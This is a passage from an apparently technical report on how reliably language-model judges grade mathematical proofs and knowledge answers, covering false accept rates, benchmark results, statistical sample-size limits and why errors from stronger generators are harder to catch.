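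It was therefore right about 41 of 48 proofs, an accuracy of 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%, which doesn't match its counts). Rejecting every proof would have scored 100%. Its precision was zero because none of the seven proofs it accepted was correct. Precision is always zero when a judge accepts any proof from a batch that contains no correct ones, and accuracy doesn't show this.

GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 incorrect proofs, a false accept rate of 14.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 28%). If one candidate in 100 were correct, then at this rate only about 6% of the proofs GPT-5 accepted would be correct, even if it accepted every correct one. Neither showing GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts fixed the problem. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and the test covered only two problems, but people run large searches on problems of this sort.

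### Results from 2026

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested newer models on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-marked proofs of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Grayzel gave the models reference solutions, and ran the two most expensive models on only 200 of the proofs, 57 correct and 143 wrong. The published agreement and F1 scores imply these rates.

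| Judge | Agreement with humans | *t* | *f* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Rejecting everything | 71.5% | 0 | 0 | – |

Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 25 of the 143 wrong proofs even though it was given a correct solution, and it cost about 100 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the proofs it accepted were nearly correct, since a proof that humans marked 5 out of 7 counts as wrong. The ranking of the judges is not reliable, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook GPT-OSS-120B on the full set of 1,000 proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 87.3% agreement and a false accept rate of about 10%, compared with 84.2% and 18% for GPT-OSS-120B.

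*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested judges without a reference solution. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of *t* and 1 − *f*, which gives a judge no advantage for rejecting everything. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the leading ones, but their false accept rates were 13.3 points higher on average. The GIMO prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, mainly by making it reject correct proofs.

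Balanced accuracy does not determine the precision ceiling. A balanced accuracy of 87.7% fixes *t* − *f* at 0.754, but at a base rate of 0.2 the ceiling could be anything from 0.50, if the judge accepts every correct proof, to 1, if it accepts no wrong ones.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, avoid this ambiguity by allowing a judge to reject at most 5% of correct proofs and measuring how many wrong ones it then catches. Each proof's score is the share of 16 readings in which the judge rejects it. They used older, weaker judges to imitate problems beyond a judge's ability. One was GPT-OSS-120B, whose results can be compared across three of these studies.

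| Test for GPT-OSS-120B | *t* | *f* | Ceiling at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerProofBench, OPC prompt | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| IMO-GradingBench (all 1,000), reference shown | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Hard2Verify (contest problems) | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Putnam100 (undergraduate contest) | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

The results in the last three rows are poor partly because the judge had to keep 95% of correct proofs, which made it lenient. Nie and colleagues chose each acceptance threshold using the test proofs, so a user who had to set it in advance would probably get slightly worse results. GPT-5-mini did better under the same rule, accepting 17% of wrong proofs on Hard2Verify, 42% on Putnam100 and 57% on FirstProof-Eval. Both models had trouble with research problems, where they accepted about 60% of wrong proofs.

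Dekoninck and colleagues gave three judges a marking scheme and compared how they graded solutions to the 2026 USAMO. The table gives the percentage of available points.

| Solutions written by | Human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
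| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

All three judges appear highly accurate on GPT-5.4's solutions, but those contain few errors to miss. On Claude Opus 4.6's solutions, which were weaker, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 19 points too many and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 too many. GPT-5.4 matched the human totals almost exactly, but the comparison somewhat overstates its accuracy. The human reviewers could see the judges' explanations, and on the two geometry problems they assumed that the judges had together found every error, so any error that all three missed there would not show up. Totals can also match while individual marks differ.

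Newer models have replaced most of the judges in these tables, but the evidence on how well they judge is more anecdotal. Nie and colleagues describe an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro missed the error. The team found it with their own method, which searches for possible errors and then checks each one separately. They also used this method to find real mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined, though the main results still held after correction. Strong judges evidently still miss errors in research papers, but we can't estimate how often from these cases.

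### Marks out of seven

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues studied whether models can give the right partial credit. They planted errors, such as an unjustified lemma, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, so that the errors matched chosen deductions in the marking scheme. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

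The study measures agreement by quadratic weighted kappa:

*κ* = 1 − Σ*w*_ij *O*_ij / Σ*w*_ij *E*_ij, with *w*_ij = (*i* − *j*)²/49

*O*_ij is how often one marker gave *i* points and the other *j*, and *E*_ij is how often that would happen if their marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because of the square, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

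The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, and 85% of their marks were within a point. All 14 models tested on this set scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Some educational researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for automated marking. Without the solution and scheme, the best model scored 0.53.

The team's method, MABGrader, treats the eight possible marks as options to be tried repeatedly. The model first writes a defence of each mark. It then rates how fair a defended mark is, and the rating becomes that mark's reward. The method picks the next mark to examine much as Monte Carlo tree search picks a partial solution, favouring marks that have a high average reward or that it has rarely examined. The table compares MABGrader after 16 rounds with a majority vote of 16 runs using an earlier prompt, ProofGrader. "Bias" is the average number of points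 above the human mark.

| Judge | *κ*, ProofGrader | *κ*, MABGrader | Bias, ProofGrader | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |

Ospanov and colleagues report a gain of 26.4%, which is the average of the four relative improvements. The best judge did not improve, so the method mostly helped weaker judges catch up. It also needs a reference solution, so it cannot be used on open problems.

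Kappa can't be converted into a false accept rate, but the bias column gives some indication of it. Three of the four models, used in the ordinary way, overscored solutions by an average of 1.3 to 2.2 points out of seven, which is enough to lift many solutions over a pass mark.

### Why test scores flatter judges

Some of the accuracy in these studies comes from cues that would be useless in a search. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on VerOPC with two classifiers that do no mathematical reasoning. One was a small neural network whose only input was a text embedding, a list of numbers summarising the problem and proof. It was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The other was a fixed rule that labelled a proof correct only if it contained a line of three dashes and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". This rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared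 with 61.4% for GPT-4.1.

The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes. In a search, all the candidates answer the same question and usually come from the same generator, so neither cue would help choose between them. Shi and Jin faced the same problem when training their judge. They removed questions whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, so that the judge could not succeed by guessing a question's difficulty.

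A test set can unintentionally contain cues that reveal which proofs are correct. In Putnam100, the correct proofs are official solutions and the wrong ones come from models, so a judge could tell them apart by style alone. In VerProofArena, most of the correct proofs come from Gemini.

Human labels are also sometimes wrong. On VerOPC, human markers are right an estimated 90.4% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only about 90.4%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.7%, which leaves little room to distinguish a good judge from an excellent one. Wrong labels can lower or raise a judge's score. A judge loses a point when it finds an error the human missed. But if both miss the same gap, the judge's false acceptance counts as correct, and this probably happens most often when the gap is subtle.

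A judge is even easier to overrate when its accuracy is reported without its error rates. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 238 proofs, each labelled by two people. Of these, 141 were correct, so a judge that accepted every proof would score 59%. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6%, and the best judge that the team trained scored 82.4%. GPT-5-mini therefore made about 60 errors, and because 97 of the proofs were wrong, its false accept rate could be anywhere from 0 to 62%.

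### How many wrong proofs a test needs

A large search on a hard question needs a false accept rate of 0.1% or less, and very few tests could detect one. Suppose a judge reads *n* independent wrong proofs and accepts none. If its true false accept rate is *f*, the probability of this is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the largest *f* that the result leaves plausible at the 95% level:

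*f* ≈ 3/*n*

If a judge accepts none of 300 wrong proofs, the upper bound on its false-accept rate *f* is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong proofs with no false accepts. If the judge accepts one wrong proof, a 1% bound takes about 470 proofs instead of 300.

VerProofBench has about 335 wrong proofs and IMO-GradingBench has 659, so even a judge that accepted none of them could only be shown to have a false accept rate *f* below 0.9% and 0.5%, respectively. The 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B with the GIMO prompt means it accepted about one wrong proof per run. With one false accept in 335, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, which would lower the ceiling at a base rate of 0.2 from 0.94 to about 0.82.

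A judge's errors on proofs of the same problem are not independent either, because a judge that accepts a faulty argument once is likely to accept it again. The 659 wrong proofs in IMO-GradingBench cover only 30 problems, about 22 proofs each. If the judge's errors on two proofs of the same problem had a correlation of 0.1, the set would carry about as much information as roughly 210 independent proofs (659/(1 + 21 × 0.1)). Adding new problems would therefore help more than adding proofs of the existing ones.

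At these rates, the human labels must also be nearly perfect. If humans had wrongly failed 1% of 3,000 proofs, a perfect judge would accept those 30 and appear to have a false accept rate of 1%. To measure a rate of 0.1%, experts would have to recheck every proof the judge accepts. This is feasible for a strict judge, which accepts few proofs, but rechecking only those proofs would not show how many correct ones the judge rejected.

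## How accurately do models judge knowledge questions?

A judge grades other models' answers to a knowledge question fairly well when it can answer the question correctly itself. Otherwise its grades are often close to guesses, and extra reasoning seems to improve them less than it does on logic puzzles.

An accounting question in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking the arithmetic isn't always enough to judge an answer. It asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. The company owes $3,000 in April 2023 and $9,000 at the end of each of the next two Marches. The experts' answer spreads the $21,000 evenly at $10,500 a year, charges nine months of that ($7,875) to 2023, and records the $4,875 still unpaid as an accrued expense. A judge can redo this arithmetic, but the method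 is right only because IFRS 16 allows a simplified treatment for low-value leases. The answer doesn't prove that this rule exists, so the judge has to know it or look it up.

### When judging is no easier than answering

The generation–verification gap is how much better a model is at judging answers to a question than at producing correct ones. The gap was large on the AIME problem at the start of this report, but when a question asks only for a fact, the judge can do little except produce its own answer and compare the two.

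Suppose the judge is the same model as the generator and accepts a candidate only if it matches a fresh answer of its own. The model gives the correct answer with probability *p* and the wrong answers with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability *p*², so the precision ceiling is

*p*² / (*p*² + *q*₁² + *q*₂² + …)

If the model is right half the time and gives three wrong answers 30%, 10% and 10% of the time, accuracy can reach at most 69%. If it is right 20% of the time and gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and two others 10% each, the limit is 10%, below the 20% from a single attempt. This judging favours whatever answer the model already tends to give, so it can't raise accuracy when the correct answer is rare.

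Real judges may do somewhat better, since a model can sometimes recognise a name it would not have produced. But on a multiple-choice question, the generator has already seen the options, so recognition gives the judge little advantage.

### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests model judges on 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark includes only questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, differences in style reveal little about which is correct. The 154 knowledge pairs use college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects and offers up to ten options per question. Of the other pairs, 98 test reasoning, mostly with logic puzzles, 56 test mathematics and 42 test programming.

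The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. The 50% that Tan and colleagues give as the score for guessing applies to a judge that picks an answer at random and keeps that choice after the swap. A judge that guesses independently each time would score 25%.

They also had four models answer the same questions directly.

| Model | Knowledge, solving | Knowledge, judging | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging |
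|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 50.7% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 62.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1% | 49.4% | 37.5% | 64.3% |

(The paper prints Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning in each other's columns. Its 67.86% is 38 of 56, and no whole number of the 98 reasoning questions gives that percentage.)

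GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only slightly more accurate at judging a pair of answers to a knowledge question than at answering the question themselves. Even this small difference may overstate how much easier judging is, because a random guess is more likely to be right with two answers than with ten options. The difference was larger in mathematics for three of the four models, although 56 problems are too few to measure it precisely.

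Models that reason at length before answering improved much more on reasoning pairs than on knowledge pairs.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% |

The two o3-mini rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the amount of reasoning. With more reasoning, the model judged 20 more of the 98 reasoning pairs correctly, but only 7 more of the 154 knowledge pairs, a gain that could be due to chance. Extra reasoning can help a judge solve a puzzle but can't supply a fact it never learned. Some of the knowledge questions also require calculation, in physics for example, so the difference may be even larger for purely factual questions.

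An overall score can hide this weakness. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 at 78.8% overall, while Tan and colleagues list it at 73.1%, with the same category scores. The higher figure weights the four categories equally, so knowledge counts for a quarter of the total although it makes up 44% of the pairs.

Newer models score much higher on JudgeBench. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report scores from March and April 2026 of 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.2% for GPT-5.4. Their method was more lenient than the original, with GPT-4o scoring 66.7% instead of 56.6%, and they don't give a separate score for the knowledge pairs.

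The reported figures allow a rough lower bound on Gemini's accuracy on knowledge pairs. Its chance-corrected agreement is lower than the 96.4% figure would imply, apparently because that figure excludes the roughly 5% of pairs that Gemini called ties. If ties count as errors, Gemini judged about 92% of all pairs correctly and missed about 29. Even if all the misses were knowledge pairs, it would have judged about 81% of the knowledge pairs correctly.

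Smaller judges remain much weaker. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports JudgeBench scores of 61.5% for Qwen3-32B, which was limited to a one-line verdict, and 76.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model a quarter of its size. On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up claims in single answers, Qwen3-32B scored 74.5%, while always giving the same reply would score 58.1%.

The high scores from 2026 are on exam questions from a public dataset. A leading model can probably answer these questions itself, and it may have been trained on them. The scores therefore don't show that judges can now grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves.

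### What happens when the judge doesn't know

Krumdick and colleagues tested this directly with 200 questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 of them, with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

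Five of the six models then acted as judges, each taking a majority vote over five runs. Every judge had also answered the questions itself, so the team could separate the questions that judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts when grading one answer at a time, measured by Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the measure used for the olympiad marks.

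| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges were close to chance on questions they had answered wrongly. Giving GPT-4o a human reference on those questions raised its agreement (kappa) from 0.16 to 0.81, so its low agreement came mainly from not having the correct answer. Those questions may also be harder to grade, and kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

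The results also show the effect of following advice from 2023 that a judge should solve the problem first and use its own solution as a reference. When GPT-4o compared two answers, this method raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions the model could answer but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't, and a judge using the method cannot tell which kind of question it has been given.

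A reference helps a judge only if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference. It rose to 0.69 with a human reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, but fell to 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference. Wrong references occur in practice, as in MT-Bench, where 15 of the 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

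Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B, given a human-written reference answer, graded better than GPT-4o without one on questions that each model had itself answered incorrectly (0.56 against 0.16). Such references are useful for benchmarks, where someone can write the answers in advance, but seldom for search.

All of these judges are now old. Newer ones can answer many more questions, so they should grade poorly on fewer, but the study gives no reason to think that they grade well on the questions they still can't answer.

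### Choosing among answers to science questions

This can hurt a search, as Iyengar's comparison on GPQA shows. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score did worse there than a single judge call per answer (about 43% against 46% to 49%), although it had easily beaten the judges on MATH-500.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, released in 2024, wrote 100 answers to each of 646 GPQA questions, and the eight models that judged MATH-500 answers also judged these. All of these models are dated, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The reversal between subjects is still useful to know, because someone who had compared the two selectors only on mathematics would have chosen the worse one for science.

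It isn't clear why the combined score failed. The reward models that contribute to it are a more likely cause than mistakes shared by all the judges, because using more judges helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500. The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested were right on 64% to 84% of mathematics pairs but only 56% to 63% of knowledge pairs, where guessing gives 50%. If reward models partly score how good an answer looks, they could easily rank a well-presented wrong answer first when they lack the relevant facts.

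### Long answers with no single key

Many knowledge questions call for several paragraphs of advice, which can't be graded against a short answer key. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built *HealthBench* for such cases. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points. GPT-4.1 judges whether a model's answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

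A physician-written rubric works like a reference answer split into separate criteria, so the model makes many easier judgments instead of one hard one. Deciding whether an answer "tells the user to seek emergency care" takes much less medical knowledge than deciding whether emergency care is needed, which the physician already settled by writing the criterion.

On 34 criteria that recur across conversations, GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of about 0.71 against physicians' labels, averaged over "met" and "not met". In five of seven subject areas, it agreed with those labels better than the average physician did. That comparison partly reflects how much physicians disagree with one another, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Neither result can be converted into a false accept rate.

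A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks about taking ibuprofen, and the rubric gives points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, suggesting paracetamol and recommending a pharmacist. An answer that does all three but gives the daily limit for paracetamol as 10 grams instead of 4 earns full marks, so a search would rank this dangerous answer level with a safe one. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" would cover the mistake, but the judge would again have to rely on its own knowledge to apply it. Rubrics are also unavailable for questions that users have just asked, because nobody has written them yet.

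Law has the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. When another language model graded their work, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. A judge at that level would often not know the law it was applying.

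### A judge that looks things up

A judge that lacks a fact may be able to look it up. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a medical judge called Med-TIV to do this. Given a question and a worked answer, it alternates between writing analysis and searching medical texts until it gives a verdict on whether the answer contains an error. The team started from Llama-3.1-8B and rewarded verdicts that matched known labels. They used 20,000 examples per round and skipped those the judge always got right or always got wrong.

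In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B generated up to 32 answers per question. Med-TIV discarded the answers it judged wrong, and the most common remaining one became the final answer. Med-PRM, an earlier medical reward model, retrieves documents only once.

| Test | Single answer | With Med-PRM | With Med-TIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 61.0% | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| MedMCQA | 56.6% | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| MMLU-Med | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
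| MedXpertQA | 12.2% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

The paper describes the MedXpertQA result as a 32% improvement, but this figure is relative. The score rose by four percentage points, and the test is so hard that most answers were still wrong.

Voting accounts for part of the gains, since choosing Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer to each question, without a judge, reached 66.4% on MedQA. The further gain from Med-TIV depended on the generator.

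| Generator | Single answer | Vote alone | Vote after Med-TIV | Added by Med-TIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% | 8.9 points |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 0.7 points |

Llama-3.1-8B, the judge's base model, scores 70.9% on MedQA by itself. The judge helped a great deal when the generator scored lower than that and hardly at all when it scored higher. This fits the finding of Krumdick and colleagues that judges grade well mainly on questions they could have answered themselves.

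The search engine added little. In a separate comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, a judge trained without search reached 69.6% on MedQA, and one trained with it reached 70.5%. With AlphaMed-7B, the scores were 76.1% and 77.1%. Each gain is about 12 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, which could be noise. Most of the benefit came from training the judge on labelled medical answers.

This may reflect the test more than the value of looking things up. MedQA questions typically describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment, so the judge has to weigh several common facts together and can't settle the answer from a textbook passage. Search should help more when an answer depends on a single obscure fact, such as the lease exemption in IFRS 16, provided the fact is in the collection and the judge detects the need to check it.

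## Which wrong answers get past a judge?

Judges are most likely to accept a wrong answer when a strong model wrote it. Such answers contain few contradictions or arithmetic errors, so the judge has to find a flaw in the reasoning itself. A false accept rate measured on one model's answers can therefore be much lower than the rate on a better model's answers.

### Fifteen models as generators and judges

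Zhou and colleagues tested how judging errors depend on the question, the generator and the judge. They used 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and judge. Of their 12 benchmarks, eight covered mathematics, one covered college-level knowledge, and three tested reasoning in ordinary language, with questions on logic, short passages and graduate-level science.

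Each model answered every question 64 times. The researchers defined a question's difficulty as the share of correct answers, averaged over the generators:

*d*(*x*) = average over generators of (number of correct answers to question *x*) / 64

A high value means an easy question. For each question, each judge then read up to eight answers from each generator, half of them correct where possible. The judge wrote an explanation and gave a single verdict without seeing the reference answer.

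### Hard questions lead to false rejections

As questions got easier, the true accept rate *t* rose steadily in all three subjects, while the false accept rate *f* showed no clear trend. In the figures Gupta and Joshi take from the study, 49.0% of correct answers were rejected on the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

The main reason seems to be that judges solve the question themselves and compare answers. A judge whose own solution is wrong then rejects a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues had another model read a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts. It found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard questions.

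A hard question therefore lowers the precision ceiling by lowering both the base rate *p* and the true accept rate *t*. If *t* drops from 0.99 to 0.51 while the false accept rate *f* stays at 0.3, the judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1.7 instead of 3.3.

A user without an answer key can still estimate a question's difficulty from how much a model's answers to it vary. The team drew eight answers to each question from the small model Qwen2.5-3B and computed the entropy of the final answers, which is 0 if all eight agree and log 8 if all eight differ. Sorting questions by this measure gave the same pattern.

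### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured false acceptances only on questions that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. As the judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so the false acceptance rate *f* rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

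Even a judge that accepted every correct answer could then multiply the odds of being right by at most 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. If a generator answers a question correctly half the time, those factors would raise its accuracy on that question to at most 0.76 and 0.55, respectively.

The likely cause is the kind of mistake each generator makes. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of calculation or fact, and missing final answers. These flaws were less common in answers from stronger generators. A strong generator may omit a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the omission is the only error for the judge to find.

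Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the trend. When a key is wrong, a strong generator is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer, and the study then counts the judge's acceptance as an error. But faulty keys can't explain most of the change. If the judge also rejected 68% of Qwen3-32B's real mistakes, about three-quarters of that model's answers marked wrong would have to be correct for the rejection rate to fall to 17%.

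The decline also appeared with a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with prompts to solve the question first or check each step. It was milder with Qwen3 judges that reason at length. Unlike the other judges, these also caught more errors on easier questions. All of these models are now old, so the rates for today's pairs of generators and judges could be quite different.

### A more capable judge helps least on the hardest questions

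Across all questions, models that solved more also judged better, and the relationship was nearly linear. It held best for questions of medium difficulty, with *d* between 0.4 and 0.5.

A model can solve a problem and still miss the error in someone else's solution. On the easiest mathematics questions, Qwen3-32B and the small Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. On hard questions, with *d* between 0.2 and 0.3, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7.

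The three subjects followed the same pattern for question difficulty and generator strength, but differed in how much a better judge helped on hard questions.

| | Mathematics | College knowledge | Ordinary-language reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 2,347 | 1,196 | 901 |
| *t* as questions get easier | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| *f* as generators improve | Rises | Rises | Rises |
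| Balanced accuracy on hard questions as judges improve | Levels off near 0.65 | Stays flat | Stays flat, below chance |

The result below chance follows from the judge solving the question itself and comparing answers. Suppose a judge gets a three-option question wrong and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer, so *t* is 0. A wrong answer is one of two options, so it matches the judge's choice about half the time, and *f* is 0.5. Balanced accuracy is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With ten options, as in the knowledge questions, *f* falls to one in nine and balanced accuracy rises to 0.44, so the effect is much less noticeable.

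These patterns affect which models are worth combining. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. Over whole subjects, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between two generators. With strong generators, using GPT-4o instead of the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, made little difference, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

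### Measuring the judge again for each new generator

If a company finds its judge's false accept rate acceptable on the current model's answers, then upgrades the model and keeps using the judge, the measured rate may no longer apply because it doesn't cover the new model's answers. Iyengar advises anyone who relies on automated checking for safety-relevant decisions to remeasure error rates whenever the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi suspect the same problem arises within a single training run as the generator improves, but they note that nobody has measured it directly.

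Repeating the measurement also takes more marking as the generator improves. Showing that *f* is below 1% requires 300 wrong answers, so experts have to mark about 600 answers if the generator is wrong half the time, and 3,000 if it is wrong a tenth of the time. A better generator's mistakes are also harder for the experts to see.

Unit tests show the same trend, although a program's style cannot influence them. Iyengar compared 17 generators on HumanEval and found the rise mentioned earlier, from 1.5% of wrong programs accepted to 31%. More able generators generally had higher false accept rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 for ten generators on MBPP, another set of short programming problems.

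Stroebl and colleagues describe a typical wrong program that passes. The task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The program also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the basic tests didn't catch because they contained only whole numbers. A better generator makes fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes involve inputs that the tests omit.

The increase may be easier to correct for models that output a score. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B to competition mathematics problems. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When he set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would give.

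The reward models had evidently given higher scores to everything the larger model wrote, right or wrong. A uniform increase harms rejection sampling with a fixed threshold, but not best-of-*N* with one generator, because the candidates keep their order. A similar shift may explain some of what Zhou and colleagues observed, since *t* rose along with *f*. However, they used yes-or-no verdicts, which have no threshold to adjust.

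Re-tuning a threshold requires a sample of the new generator's answers that are known to be correct. With 100 of them, the estimated share that passes is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. No such sample exists for questions that nobody can yet answer, and a threshold set on easier questions may be wrong for harder ones, where judges recognise fewer correct answers. The evidence also covers only two generators from one family, so it doesn't show that re-tuning would work after a large change in how models reason.

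### Fluent proofs with an invalid step

A judge may supply a missing premise without noticing that the candidate solution left it out. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives a small example from a logic puzzle with a numbered rule that "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". A solution by the open model QwQ-32B went from the two facts to the conclusion without citing the rule. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. A human marker might well forgive the omission, since the puzzle included the rule.

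The same tolerance is more serious when the missing premise is false. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions. One question was whether two probability measures are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. The measures are not equivalent, but one proof concluded that they are, based on another equivalence described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That second equivalence is also false, but the rest of the proof followed correctly from it.

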